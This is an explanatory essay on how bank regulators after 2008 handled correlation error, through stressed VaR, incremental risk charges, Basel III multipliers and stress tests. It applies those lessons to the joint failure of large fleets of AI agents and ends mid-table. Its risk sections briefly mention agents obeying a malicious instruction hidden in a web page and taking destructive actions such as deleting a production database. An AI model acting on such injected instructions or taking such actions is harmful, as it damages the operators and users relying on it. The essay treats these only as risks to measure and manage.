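# Bank reforms against correlation error after 2008, and their use for the joint failure of AI agents

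## What correlation error is, and why it matters for many copies of one model

Correlation model error is the loss or harm from relying on a wrong estimate, or a wrong mathematical form, of how outcomes depend on each other. The best-known case is the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks, investors and credit rating agencies (firms that grade how safe a debt is) had badly underestimated how many mortgages, and securities built from them, would go bad together. Bank regulators then spent more than a decade changing their rules on capital, stress testing and the use of models.

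Operators of AI agents face a similar problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it, often in pursuit of a set goal. A company can run hundreds or thousands of instances of one agent. A fleet is a group of agent instances that are deployed at the same time and share a model, prompts, tools or credentials. Joint failure means that a large share of a fleet, or of a loan portfolio, fails in the same period.

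### The error before 2008

In the years before the crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool, ranked by priority. Junior claims took the first losses. Senior claims lost money only after the junior ones were wiped out, so they were safe as long as many loans did not default at once. By mid-2007, some 37,000 of these "structured" products in the United States alone carried the rating agencies' top grade, AAA, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009). Worldwide, about 60 percent of structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues.

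Each of those grades rested on an estimate of how likely the underlying debts were to default together, and the agencies had little evidence for these estimates. Gary Witt, a former manager at the agency Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the firm had no good model for the correlations and "made them up" by asking its analysts how related they thought the various types of mortgage security were. Later estimates used data, but from years of rising house prices and very few late payments. Moody's ended up with a lower correlation between two mortgage securities than between two securities backed by credit card or car loans. The standard rating software then used a single fixed estimate in booms and slumps alike. Basel II, the international capital standard of the time, similarly fixed the correlation between home-loan borrowers' finances at 15 percent.

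A simulation by Coval and colleagues illustrates how much ratings depended on the assumed default correlation. They took the middle-ranking claims on 40 pools of 100 bonds, with a default correlation of 0.2 inside each pool, and repackaged them into new claims. One of these earned a AAA rating, although it was not the most senior. At a correlation of 0.6, the same claim rated C, near the bottom of the scale, and lost a quarter of its expected payoff, even though the underlying bonds defaulted no more often. When house prices fell nationwide, mortgage securities "stopped performing at roughly the same time", as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put it. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the initially AAA claims on pools of asset-backed securities, and it later adopted correlations two to three times as high as its old ones. Default rates and the sums that lenders recovered after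 default were also worse than expected, so the correlation error does not explain the whole loss.

### Correlation and the measures that depend on it

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how strongly two outcomes move together. For two failures that each have probability p, it shows how far the chance of both, p₂, departs from independence:

ρ = (p₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Coval and colleagues use two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the correlation ρ is 0 and both bonds default 1 percent of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, ρ is 1 and both default 10 percent of the time. The average number of defaults is 0.2 in either case, because averages add up whether or not the defaults are linked. Correlation changes only how the risk is distributed. As ρ goes from 0 to 1, the risk on a senior claim that fails only when both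 bonds default rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, while the risk on a junior claim that fails when either bond defaults falls from 19 percent to 10 percent.

In a group of n members, the average number of failures is np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures the spread around that average, is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The formula multiplies ρ by 1 for a pair and by 999 for a group of 1,000, so a correlation that looks negligible between two members can account for most of the variance in a large group.

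A common shock is a single event that hits many members of a group at once, as the nationwide fall in house prices hit mortgages everywhere. Contagion is the spread of failure from one member to another, as when one bank cannot pay a second, which then cannot pay a third. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model both for fleets of agents. In their contagion model, agents are linked at random, and the outcome depends on how many others a failed agent causes to fail on average. With 20 links per agent and a 4 percent chance of transmission along each, that number is 0.8 and an outbreak dies out. At 10 percent it is 2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80 percent of the fleet. Cutting links therefore limits contagion but does not protect against a common shock, which can reach every agent without them.

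Banks mainly use two measures to describe rare, large losses (the "tail" of the distribution). Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. A bank with a ten-day VaR of $50 million at 99 percent should lose more than that in about one ten-day period out of a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst *x* percent of outcomes, for a stated *x*. If the bank's losses in the worst 1 percent of those periods average $80 million, its expected shortfall at 99 percent is $80 million.

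Capital is a bank's own money, which absorbs losses first. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 before depositors lose anything. Banks cover average losses through interest rates and provisions, and capital covers losses beyond the average, up to some high percentile. Diversification credit is the reduction in required capital, or in estimated risk, that a bank gets because its assets are not all expected to fail together. For example, two loan books that need $8 of capital each separately might need only $12 combined. If the bank underestimates the correlation between them, the credit is too large and the capital too small. According to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011), most banks' trading losses in the crisis were significantly higher than their minimum capital. The Committee, which sets international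 standards for bank supervisors, responded by adding a "stressed" VaR based on a year of heavy losses.

### When an agent fails, and what its copies have in common

A loan fails when the borrower stops paying, but somebody has to choose what counts as failure for an agent. It could be a destructive action such as deleting a production database, a wrong decision such as approving a fraudulent invoice, or a breach of the operator's instructions such as sending customer records outside the company. Nagaraj and Lee leave the choice to whoever deploys the agents, who might list outages, data loss and weakened security for coding agents, or patient harm and loss of privacy for agents in a clinic.

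The choice of what to count as a failure affects correlation as well as frequency. A thousand agents might make unrelated arithmetic errors but all obey the same malicious instruction hidden in a web page, so an estimate for one kind of failure is poor evidence about another. Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, the mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes probability and severity. A count of failures leaves out severity, so thirty misfiled invoices and thirty deleted databases both count as thirty failures.

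Instances of one model run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so they have the same blind spots. They often also have the same prompt, tools and credentials, and depend on the same provider's servers. Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure mode "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs or scenarios. In Nagaraj and Lee's account, a bad update or a poisoned piece of shared software is a common shock to the whole fleet. Deliberate attack adds to the risk, because an exploit that works on one copy will probably work on the others, and a large uniform fleet is a more rewarding target.

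Copies of one model are still not perfectly correlated, because they work on different tasks and their outputs vary by chance. A shared flaw can stay dormant in nearly all of them until every agent meets the same trigger at once. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published some measurements of how often this happens. Using different models does not always eliminate the correlation either. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with no model in common can still be correlated if they defer to each other more under stress.

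### A fleet of 1,000 agents

In a fleet of 1,000 agents that each have a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day, ten fail on an average day. If they fail independently, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of more than 30 in one day is about 6.4 in 100 million, or once in roughly 43,000 years.

Now suppose that on one day in 1,000 a common shock makes every agent fail. To keep each agent's average at 1 percent, the chance of an independent failure on the remaining days has to drop to 0.009/0.999, or about 0.9 percent. The fleet still averages ten failures a day. But the chance of more than 30 failures in a day is now one in 1,000, or about once in 2.7 years. That is more than 15,000 times as high as it would be without the shock.

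| Daily failures in a fleet of 1,000 | Independent | With a common shock on one day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between two agents | 0 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 31.5 |
| Chance of more than 30 | about 1 in 16 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| VaR at 99 percent | 18 | 17 |
| Expected shortfall at 99 percent | 19 | 116 |
| Expected shortfall at 99.9 percent | 22 | 1,000 |

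The correlation is only 0.10, which most people would call weak. VaR at 99 percent improves, because ordinary days are slightly calmer and the disaster lies beyond the 99th percentile, where VaR does not measure losses. Expected shortfall, which averages all the losses in the tail, rises sixfold.

The bottom row shows the diversification credit, which is the sum of the agents' stand-alone shortfalls minus the fleet's shortfall. Each agent is in failure throughout its worst 0.1 percent of days, so the stand-alone shortfalls add up to 1,000. The independent fleet's shortfall is 22, so its credit is 978. With the common shock, the credit is zero. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a fleet on one base model earns essentially no diversification credit, which seems right at this confidence level but too strong in general. At 99 percent, the fleet with the common shock has a shortfall of only 116, so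 it keeps most of its credit. The size of the credit depends on how rare the shock is and on the confidence level.

A larger fleet would not help much. Nagaraj and Lee prove that as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent tends to

M·s/(1 − τ) + μ

where M is the extra harm that the shock does to an agent, s the probability of the shock, τ the confidence level and μ the average harm from independent failures. (The formula holds for shocks no more frequent than 1 − τ.) With the numbers above and τ at 99 percent, the limit is 10.8 percent of the fleet. A fleet of 1,000 is already at 11.6 percent, so multiplying it by a thousand would gain less than one percentage point. If all failures were independent, the same figure would fall from 1.9 percent towards 1. The theorem takes the existence of the shock as given, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that their own parameter values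 are illustrative and do not come from any real deployment. What it establishes is that if such a shock exists, adding more copies of the same agent will not dilute it.

Even a correct correlation does not determine how often many agents fail together. In another fleet, on one day in 100, every agent's chance of failure rises to 32 percent, and on all other days it is just under 0.7 percent. The fleet again averages ten failures a day, and the correlation between two agents is again 0.10. This fleet passes 30 failures three or four times a year, ten times as often as the fleet with the common shock, but it practically never loses all 1,000 agents. An operator who needs some agents to survive every day would much prefer this fleet, while one who can cope with at most 30 failures would prefer the fleet with the common shock. Because ρ is the same for both fleets, a model can have the right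 ρ and still have the wrong mathematical form, which is the second half of the definition of correlation model error.

An operator would also be unlikely to learn ρ from experience in time. There is a 69 percent chance that the one-in-1,000 shock doesn't occur in a full year, and about a one-in-three chance that it doesn't occur in three years. In the logs from such a period, each agent would fail on 0.9 percent of days, independently of the others, and a careful statistician could reasonably estimate the correlation at zero. Moody's was in much the same position with its mortgage data, which came from years of rising house prices.

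The record for agents is even shorter, and a new model version may make it irrelevant. Bank supervisors after 2008 also had to act without a reliable estimate of correlation. Some of their reforms aimed to improve the estimate, while others aimed to limit the damage when it was wrong. Which of these practices help when the correlation cannot be known well?

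## 2009–2011: capital rules calibrated to the crisis

The Basel Committee first responded to the crisis by including data from it in the calculation of banks' capital requirements. In July 2009 it published new rules, known as Basel 2.5, for banks' trading books, which hold the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks buy to trade. The Basel Committee (2010) later gave banks until the end of 2011 to comply.

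Under the old rules, a bank with an approved model could calculate VaR from one year of recent market data. A bank that did so at the end of 2006 used data only from calm markets. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for computing capital for incremental risk in the trading book* (2009) acknowledged that such short windows can produce too little capital after a quiet period. Basel 2.5 kept the old VaR charge and added others.

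### Stressed VaR

Stressed VaR is the VaR that today's portfolio would have if markets behaved as they did in a past year of severe stress. Like ordinary VaR, it uses a 99 percent confidence level and a ten-day horizon. The bank picks a continuous 12-month period of significant stress relevant to its portfolio, and its supervisor must approve the choice. The Basel Committee suggested that a year including the losses of 2007 and 2008 would suit many portfolios, but banks also had to consider other periods.

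The capital requirement c is the sum of two parts:

c = max(VaR, m_c × VaR_avg) + max(sVaR, m_s × sVaR_avg)

VaR and sVaR are the latest ordinary and stressed figures, and the averages cover the preceding 60 business days. The multipliers m_c and m_s are each at least 3. Supervisors can set them higher for banks with weak risk management, and they rise by up to 1 for a bank whose losses exceed its ordinary VaR too often. If a bank's ordinary VaR averages $10 million and its stressed VaR $26 million, and both multipliers are 3, the old rule gives a charge of $30 million and the new one $108 million.

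Many banks calculate VaR by historical simulation, which carries the correlations of the stress year into today's portfolio without anyone estimating them. Take a bank that holds $100 million of shares and $100 million of corporate bonds:

1. The bank lists the market moves of the stress year with one row per date, so that each row holds the change in shares and the change in bonds on the same day.
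2. It applies a row to the positions it holds today. If shares fell 8 percent on a given date and bonds fell 5 percent, today's portfolio would lose $13 million.
3. It does the same for all of the roughly 250 trading days in the year.
4. It sorts the 250 results. About 1 percent of them, two or three days, lie beyond the 99th percentile, so the third-worst loss is a reasonable figure for one-day VaR.
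5. It converts the result to ten days, often by multiplying by the square root of ten.

None of these steps uses a correlation coefficient. The correlation is already in the data, because each row records how the assets moved on the same day. Shuffling the bond column would usually pair the 8 percent fall in shares with an ordinary day for bonds, and the loss would be closer to $8 million. Intact rows also preserve patterns that a single coefficient misses, such as two assets that are nearly unrelated on most days but crash together. This gives some protection against assuming the wrong mathematical form for the relationship between assets, as well as the wrong number for their correlation.

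Banks were free to use other methods. With a variance-covariance matrix, for example, the bank does estimate correlations, from the stress year's data. (JPMorgan switched to a new VaR model shortly before its large derivatives losses of 2012.)

### What a rise in correlation does

Suppose a bank has two positions, each with a ten-day standard deviation of $5 million, and returns follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the whole is

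σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and VaR at 99 percent is 2.33 times σ. The table shows what happens when only the correlation ρ changes.

| $ million | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the portfolio | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| VaR at 99 percent | 18.0 | 22.1 |
| Sum of the two stand-alone VaRs | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Diversification credit | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| VaR if the bank bets against the second asset | 14.7 | 7.4 |

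VaR rises by 22 percent although neither asset has become riskier, and more than three-quarters of the diversification credit disappears. With 100 positions instead of two, the same change in correlation nearly doubles VaR. But in the last row, where the bank owns one asset and has bet against the other, VaR halves because the positions offset each other better as correlation rises.

In early 2009 the Basel Committee asked banks to calculate the new charges on their actual portfolios. According to its *Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (2009), stressed VaR was on average 2.6 times ordinary VaR for the same portfolio. Stressed VaR generally showed no less diversification than ordinary VaR, even though correlations are supposed to rise in a crisis. Its diversification effect averaged 99.8 percent of the effect in ordinary VaR, and individual banks ranged from 36 to 197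 percent. The offsetting case may help to explain why the effect was not generally smaller.

So for the average bank, the crisis year seems to have raised VaR mainly through bigger price moves. But the study measured diversification only between broad sub-portfolios, so it would have missed a rise in correlation within them. Stressed VaR made banks hold more capital against a crisis, but the evidence that it corrected the correlations they used is much weaker.

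### Defaults and downgrades

A ten-day VaR is a poor measure of events that unfold over months, and it did not capture most of the large trading-book losses in the crisis. The Basel Committee noted that these losses came from downgrades, wider credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) and markets in which nobody would buy, rather than from actual defaults. The Committee had been planning a capital charge for default alone, and in March 2008 it decided to extend the charge beyond default.

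The result was the incremental risk charge, which covers losses from default and downgrade on bonds and credit derivatives, but not on securitised products. A bank estimates the loss it would exceed in only one year out of 1,000 (99.9 percent confidence over one year). It must assume that selling or hedging a position takes at least three months. The charge is the latest estimate or the 12-week average, whichever is higher, with no multiplier.

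In the impact study, the new charge was on average nine times the surcharge it replaced. Including downgrades and other non-default risks made it about a third larger than a charge for default alone.

Correlation is harder to handle in the incremental risk charge than in stressed VaR. Banks build their own models for the charge, so they decide how far defaults and downgrades cluster, and no bank has 1,000 years of records to check a one-in-1,000 loss against. The impact study gives a small example of a modelling error. To meet the deadline, one bank had treated downgrades and defaults as independent events, although they are mutually exclusive.

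### Correlation trading and resecuritisations

The Basel Committee treated securitised products more harshly. It wrote that it "has not yet agreed that currently existing methodologies used by banks adequately capture" the incremental risks of all such products. Until it was satisfied that they did, banks would generally have to use standard charges that the Committee had set in advance.

The Basel trading book rules made one exception, for correlation trading. Correlation traders buy and sell claims on pools of corporate debt, whose prices depend on how likely the companies are to default together. A claim's "implied correlation" is the correlation at which a pricing model reproduces its price. Implied correlation changes from day to day, so a bank can lose money even if no company defaults. The exception covered only claims on companies whose debt trades in a liquid market, which excluded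 mortgages and consumer loans. *Risk.net* reported the exception under the headline *Correlation desks win relief from Basel trading book rules*.

With its supervisor's permission, a bank could calculate a "comprehensive risk measure" for this portfolio, again at 99.9 percent over one year. The model had to cover all price risks, including swings in implied correlation, the order in which companies default, changes in how much creditors recover, and hedges that stop working. The Committee did not fully trust the result, so it set a floor at 8 percent of the standard charge. If the standard charge is $500 million and the bank's model gives $25 million, the bank has to hold $40 million. The floor is low, since a model could cut the standard charge by 92 percent before reaching it.

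Banks that used the exception also had to run prescribed stress scenarios every week. An annex to the rules lists five periods of up to three months. Credit spreads rose sharply in three of them, including 8 September to 5 December 2008, and fell sharply in the other two, in spring 2008 and spring 2009. Falling spreads matter because they cause losses for traders who have bought protection against default.

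For each period, the bank shifts every credit-related input, including implied correlation, by the amount that input moved at the time. It applies the shifts all at once and keeps its positions fixed, so it cannot assume it would have hedged along the way. It then repeats each scenario with the sudden default of one, two, three and four companies, choosing those whose failure would cost it most and assuming it recovers nothing from them. That makes at least 25 runs a week. If the losses are well above the modelled capital, the supervisor can add a further charge.

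The default scenarios seem to be the package's best safeguard against correlation error. The bank chooses the four companies by the damage their defaults would do, so nobody has to estimate how likely they are to fail together.

Resecuritisations, which are claims on pools of other securitised claims, did not qualify for the exception. The Basel Committee's *Proposed enhancements to the Basel II framework* (2009) explained that the crisis had shown them to be more correlated with systematic risk, meaning risk that affects the whole economy. GlobalCapital's *Basel II And The Potential 'Double-Counting' Of Risks Within Re-Securitization Capital Charges* describes how a bad economy causes correlated losses in the lower pool, which the second layer magnifies. In calm years the same products do better than average, so a model fitted to those years would have rated them very safe.

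The standard charge for resecuritisations in the top rating band was 3.2 percent of their value, twice the charge for ordinary securitisations. For the BB band it was 52 percent, compared with 28 percent. These charges still depended on the agencies' ratings, and therefore on their correlation estimates. A charge of 3.2 percent would have covered little of the loss on the repackaged AAA claim in Coval and colleagues' simulation.

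### Large financial firms and wrong-way risk

Basel 2.5 dealt with trading. Basel III, the broader reform that followed in 2010, also changed a correlation that banks use for ordinary lending. Under the formula in the text published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, the Committee's host), a bank does not estimate this correlation. It follows from the borrower's annual probability of default, PD:

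R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50·PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

R stands for asset correlation, the degree to which the values of different borrowers' assets move together. It slides from 0.24 for the safest borrowers to 0.12 for the riskiest. Before an adjustment for the loan's maturity, the capital per dollar lent is

K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − LGD × PD

LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses after a default, N is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is its inverse. The term with N is the default rate in a bad year of the kind expected once in 1,000 years.

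Basel III multiplies the correlation R by 1.25 for loans to large financial firms. For a borrower with a 0.5 percent chance of default and a loss given default (LGD) of 45 percent, this raises R from 0.21 to 0.27 and the default rate in the bad year from 9.8 to 12.6 percent. The capital on a $100 loan rises by 31 percent, from $4.17 to $5.46.

The Basel Committee based the multiplier on its own empirical work. Its December 2009 proposal, *Strengthening the resilience of the banking sector*, reported that asset correlations were "at least 25% higher" for financial firms than for others. A multiplier of 1.25 is the lowest value consistent with that finding. The proposal applied the multiplier to regulated firms with at least $25 billion in assets, but the final text raised the threshold to $100 billion. The multiplier also covers unregulated financial firms of any size.

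Basel III also changed how banks measure what their trading partners, or counterparties, might owe them. A bank knows roughly how much it could lose on a loan, but the amount a counterparty owes on a derivative depends on the market. In the crisis, counterparties weakened just when markets were most volatile and they owed the most. Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for exposure that grows as the counterparty becomes more likely to default.

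A bank with its own exposure model now has to run it twice, once with current data and once with three years of data that include a period when its counterparties' credit spreads were stressed. It uses whichever run gives the higher capital for the whole portfolio. To check the stressed version, it has to build benchmark portfolios and measure them with the volatilities and correlations of the stress period.

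The Committee distinguishes two forms of wrong-way risk. Specific wrong-way risk comes from the trade itself, such as when a company sells options that pay out if its own share price falls. General wrong-way risk arises when counterparties become more likely to default as the whole market moves against them.

The Committee imposed an explicit charge for specific wrong-way risk where a legal connection exists. If a bank buys protection against a company's default from one of that company's subsidiaries, it must exclude the trade from the group of trades that can offset each other. It must then measure its exposure as if the company were in liquidation, and assume that it recovers nothing from the subsidiary. This amounts to assuming that the two fail together, so the bank doesn't need to estimate their correlation.

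The Committee concluded that an explicit charge for general wrong-way risk would be extremely difficult. It relied instead on the stressed calibration, the higher correlation for financial firms and an existing multiplier on exposures, normally 1.4. Its main example from the crisis was the protection that banks had bought from monolines, which are specialist bond insurers. Most monolines appear to have had no legal connection to the securities they insured, so the explicit charge for specific wrong-way risk would not have applied to them.

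### Double counting and the choice of year

Adding stressed VaR to ordinary VaR counts some risk twice. If the past year is also the worst year on record, both figures come from the same data and the bank has to hold capital equal to six times its VaR. Two Bank of America executives complained that some of the changes would "effectively just scale up capital requirements in current VaR models", according to American Banker's *Basel Rule on Trading to Force Capital Up*.

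The Basel Committee answered in part that stressed VaR makes capital requirements less cyclical. In the earlier example, when a crisis pushes ordinary VaR from $10 million to $26 million, the old charge jumps by 160 percent, just when capital is hard to raise. The new charge rises by 44 percent, from $108 million to $156 million. This is a good argument for including a stress year, but a weaker one for adding stressed VaR to ordinary VaR. Taking the higher of the two, as Basel III does for counterparty exposure, would have kept the charge at $78 million throughout, so the main effect of adding them is to require more capital.

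The Committee removed one overlap by letting banks leave default and downgrade risk out of VaR where the incremental risk charge already covered it. For the comprehensive risk measure, it ruled out any adjustment for double counting.

The impact study, with data from 43 banks in ten countries, shows how much capital was at stake:

| Increase in market-risk capital | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
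| Stressed VaR | 110.8% | 63.2% |
| Incremental risk charge | 102.7% | 60.4% |
| Resecuritisation charges | 92.7% | 1.8% |
| All changes studied | 223.7% | 102.0% |

The rows do not add up because different banks reported on different charges. At one bank the requirement fell by 19.5 percent, and at another it rose by more than 1,100 percent. Market risk made up about 7 percent of the average bank's requirement, so total required capital rose by only 11.5 percent. In July 2009 the Basel Committee had promised to review the multipliers in light of the study, but the 2011 text still has a minimum of 3 for both.

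The choice of stress year is a modelling decision. The worst year for a bank that owns corporate bonds may be a good one for a bank that has bet against them, and a trading portfolio can change substantially between reviews. One bank in the study had a stressed VaR of only 68 percent of its ordinary VaR, which the Basel Committee attributed to the composition of its portfolio. The main safeguard is that supervisors approve the year and review it regularly. A bank must use one continuous year, so it cannot combine the worst months of two crises.

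Even a well-chosen year contains few observations of the kind that matter. It has about 25 separate ten-day periods, and 1 percent of 25 is a quarter of an observation. Scaling up from daily data avoids the shortage only by assuming that losses on successive days are unrelated, which is doubtful in a crisis. (The Committee later replaced both VaR figures with expected shortfall.)

Historical simulation also cannot produce a combination of moves that did not occur in the chosen year. If shares and government bonds never fell together in that year, a bank that relies on one to offset the other will look safe. The Basel Committee left this problem to stress testing. Banks had to test their portfolios against the most extreme correlations in the historical record, because in past crises some had come close to 1 or −1 for several days. They also had to devise the scenarios that would be worst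 for their own portfolios. However, outside correlation trading, the results did not enter the capital formula, and each bank largely decided how severe to make its own scenarios.

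## 2009 onward: supervisory stress tests

In February 2009 US supervisors set a single severe stress-test scenario for the largest banks, which had previously chosen how severe their own tests were. Any bank the test showed to have too little capital had to raise more.

### How a scenario replaces a correlation estimate

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of mortgages and $100 billion of credit card loans. The mortgages lose $0.2 billion for every 1 percent fall in house prices, and the card loans lose $2 billion for every percentage point that unemployment rises. The bank therefore loses $6 billion on mortgages if house prices fall by 30 percent, and $10 billion on cards if unemployment rises by 5 points.

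A bank that treats these as two separate risks needs a correlation, ρ, to combine them. The square-root formula for two trading positions, applied to these losses, gives a combined loss of $11.7 billion if ρ is 0, $14 billion if it is 0.5 and $16 billion if it is 1. With a scenario, the bank doesn't have to choose a correlation. The scenario assumes that house prices fall by 30 percent and unemployment rises by 5 points in the same recession, so both losses rise together and the bank adds $6 billion to $10 billion.

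More generally, the loss on portfolio i is a_i + b_i·X + e_i, where X is the state of the economy, b_i is the portfolio's sensitivity to it and e_i is everything else. Once the scenario fixes X, the expected total loss is the sum of a_i + b_i·X over all portfolios. Expected losses add up regardless of correlation, so nobody has to estimate the correlation that X causes.

A stress test estimates the loss if the scenario happens, but not the chance that it will, and that chance still depends on how house prices and unemployment move together. The test also misses any common cause that the scenario leaves out, such as the rise in interest rates that preceded the US bank failures of 2023.

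### The first test, in 2009

The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, or SCAP, covered the 19 US bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets. Together they held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), supervisors gave the banks a baseline scenario, taken from private forecasts, and a "more adverse" one:

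| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| House prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wanted a scenario that was "severe but plausible" rather than the worst case. From past forecasting errors, it estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the scenario. It also put the chance of house prices as low as the scenario's at roughly 10 percent, but gave no figure for the chance of both. That chance would be about 1 percent if the two were unrelated and about 10 percent if they always occurred together. By late April, before the results came out, forecasters already expected unemployment to average 9.3 percent in 2010, a third of the way from the milder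 scenario to the severe one.

Banks projected their own losses and income for 2009 and 2010. Supervisors gave them a range of typical loss rates for each kind of loan, and a bank could depart from the range only if it had evidence. More than 150 supervisors, analysts and economists then compared the projections with independent estimates. The Federal Reserve published the results in May 2009 in a second paper under the same title. Its loss rates show how the scenario raised losses everywhere at once:

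| Two-year loss rate | Range given to banks, baseline | Range given to banks, more adverse | Supervisors' estimate, more adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 5–6% | 7–8.5% | 8.8% |
| Second mortgages | 9–12% | 12–16% | 13.8% |
| Business loans | 3–4% | 5–8% | 6.1% |
| Commercial property | 5–7.5% | 9–12% | 8.5% |
| Credit cards | 12–17% | 18–20% | 22.5% |

Under the more adverse scenario, estimated losses on all loans were 9.1 percent, higher than in any two years since 1921, including the 1930s. Estimated losses on first mortgages in the same scenario ranged from 3.4 percent at KeyCorp to 11.9 percent at Wells Fargo, because the banks had lent to different borrowers in different places and years.

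Projected losses were $599.2 billion. About $455 billion of this was on loans, and $99.3 billion was on trading and counterparties at the five banks with the largest trading books. Supervisors counted $362.9 billion of income, net of additions to reserves, against the losses. They then required each bank to end 2010 with common equity above 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets (assets scaled by their risk under the rules) and Tier 1 capital, a broader measure, above 6 percent.

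Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by $185 billion in total, and Citigroup and Bank of America made up three-quarters of that. Nearly all the banks had enough Tier 1 capital, but too little of it was common equity. By the time the results were published, capital measures and better first-quarter earnings had cut the shortfall to $74.6 billion. Citigroup accounted for $87.1 billion of the reduction, partly by exchanging preferred shares for common ones, which improves the quality of a bank's capital but brings in no new money. By November, common equity at the ten banks had risen by more than $77 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009).

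### How the annual test sets a capital buffer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the test an annual requirement. Banks still run their own projections, but the Federal Reserve now calculates the official results with its own models, using detailed data that the banks supply. Since 2020 those results have fed directly into each bank's capital requirement. For a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of common equity, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

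1. **Scenario.** The Federal Reserve sets paths for the economy and financial markets. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property by 39 percent, as reported in RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).
2. **Losses.** Models translate those paths into losses. For many loans, the expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost after default times the amount owed, and the first two get worse with the economy. The example bank loses $70 billion.
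3. **Income.** Other models project interest and fees, less running costs. The bank earns $40 billion.
4. **Capital path.** The Federal Reserve tracks capital over nine quarters. Leaving taxes aside, the bank's common equity falls by $30 billion, and its ratio drops from 12 percent to a low of 9 percent.
5. **Buffer.** The "stress capital buffer" is the fall in the ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. If the dividends are worth 0.5 percent, the buffer is 3.5 percent. The bank must then hold 4.5 percent plus 3.5 percent, or 8 percent, before any surcharge for very large banks.

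The test treats each bank separately, so a surplus at one cannot cover a shortfall at another. It also doesn't usually model contagion. If one bank's forced sales would lower the prices of assets that other banks hold, the test counts the other banks' losses only to the extent that the scenario already includes those lower prices.

Banks with large trading books also face the global market shock, a sudden change in interest rates, exchange rates, share prices, credit spreads and commodity prices. The 2009 version copied the market moves of the second half of 2008. In the annual tests, the Federal Reserve designs the shock and counts the losses at the start of the test period, before the bank has earned anything to offset them.

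Since 2014, banks with large trading or custody businesses have also had to assume that a counterparty defaults. Each bank revalues its trades after the market shock, then assumes the failure of the counterparty whose default would cost it most, excluding certain governments and clearing houses. As with the sudden defaults in the Basel scenarios for correlation trading, nobody has to estimate how likely the failure is. But one default may be too few if several counterparties have made the same bets. In a separate exploratory exercise in 2024, which had no effect on capital requirements, the Federal Reserve assumed that five large hedge funds failed together.

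### Correlation as an input and correlation by implication

Supervisory stress tests leave correlation almost entirely implicit. The 2009 economic scenario specified growth, unemployment and house prices, but no correlation that a supervisor could raise or lower. Mortgages and card loans did badly together because the recession hit both. The 2009 trading shock worked the same way, applying price moves from a single period to everything the bank held.

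The Basel scenarios for correlation trading are a published example of a direct shock, because the bank shifts implied correlation itself. For an ordinary loan book, a direct shock would change ρ in the square-root formula, raising the loss from $11.7 billion to $16 billion.

A direct shock to correlations at least lets reviewers see the assumed correlation. In a scenario test, a modeller who underestimates how strongly credit card losses respond to unemployment also underestimates how closely they move with mortgage losses, but there is no correlation figure for a reviewer to question.

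### Sensitivity analysis and reverse stress tests

Sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the rest constant. For the bank with mortgages and card loans, the loss grows by $2 billion if house prices fall 40 percent instead of 30, and by the same amount if unemployment is one percentage point higher. In 2009, supervisors asked some banks to analyze their projections this way.

Changing one input at a time takes little effort and shows which assumptions deserve the most scrutiny, but it can miss the combined effect of several changes. Many homeowners default only when they have lost their job and also owe more than the house is worth. Falling house prices and rising unemployment can therefore cause more defaults together than the separate results suggest.

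A reverse stress test starts from failure and works backward to the scenarios that would cause it. The Basel Committee recommended the method to banks in 2009, and British regulators soon made it compulsory. If the example bank fails once it loses $20 billion, the fatal combinations all lie on or beyond the line

0.2h + 2u = 20

where h is the percentage fall in house prices and u is the rise in unemployment in points. A rise of 10 points is enough with house prices unchanged. So is a rise of 7 points with a 30 percent fall in prices. The bank then looks for the most plausible combination and asks what could bring it about and what would prevent it.

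Finding the line takes no correlation, but judging which point on it is most plausible does. Assume that h and u are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 10 percent and 2 points:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely fatal fall in house prices | 20% | 32% |
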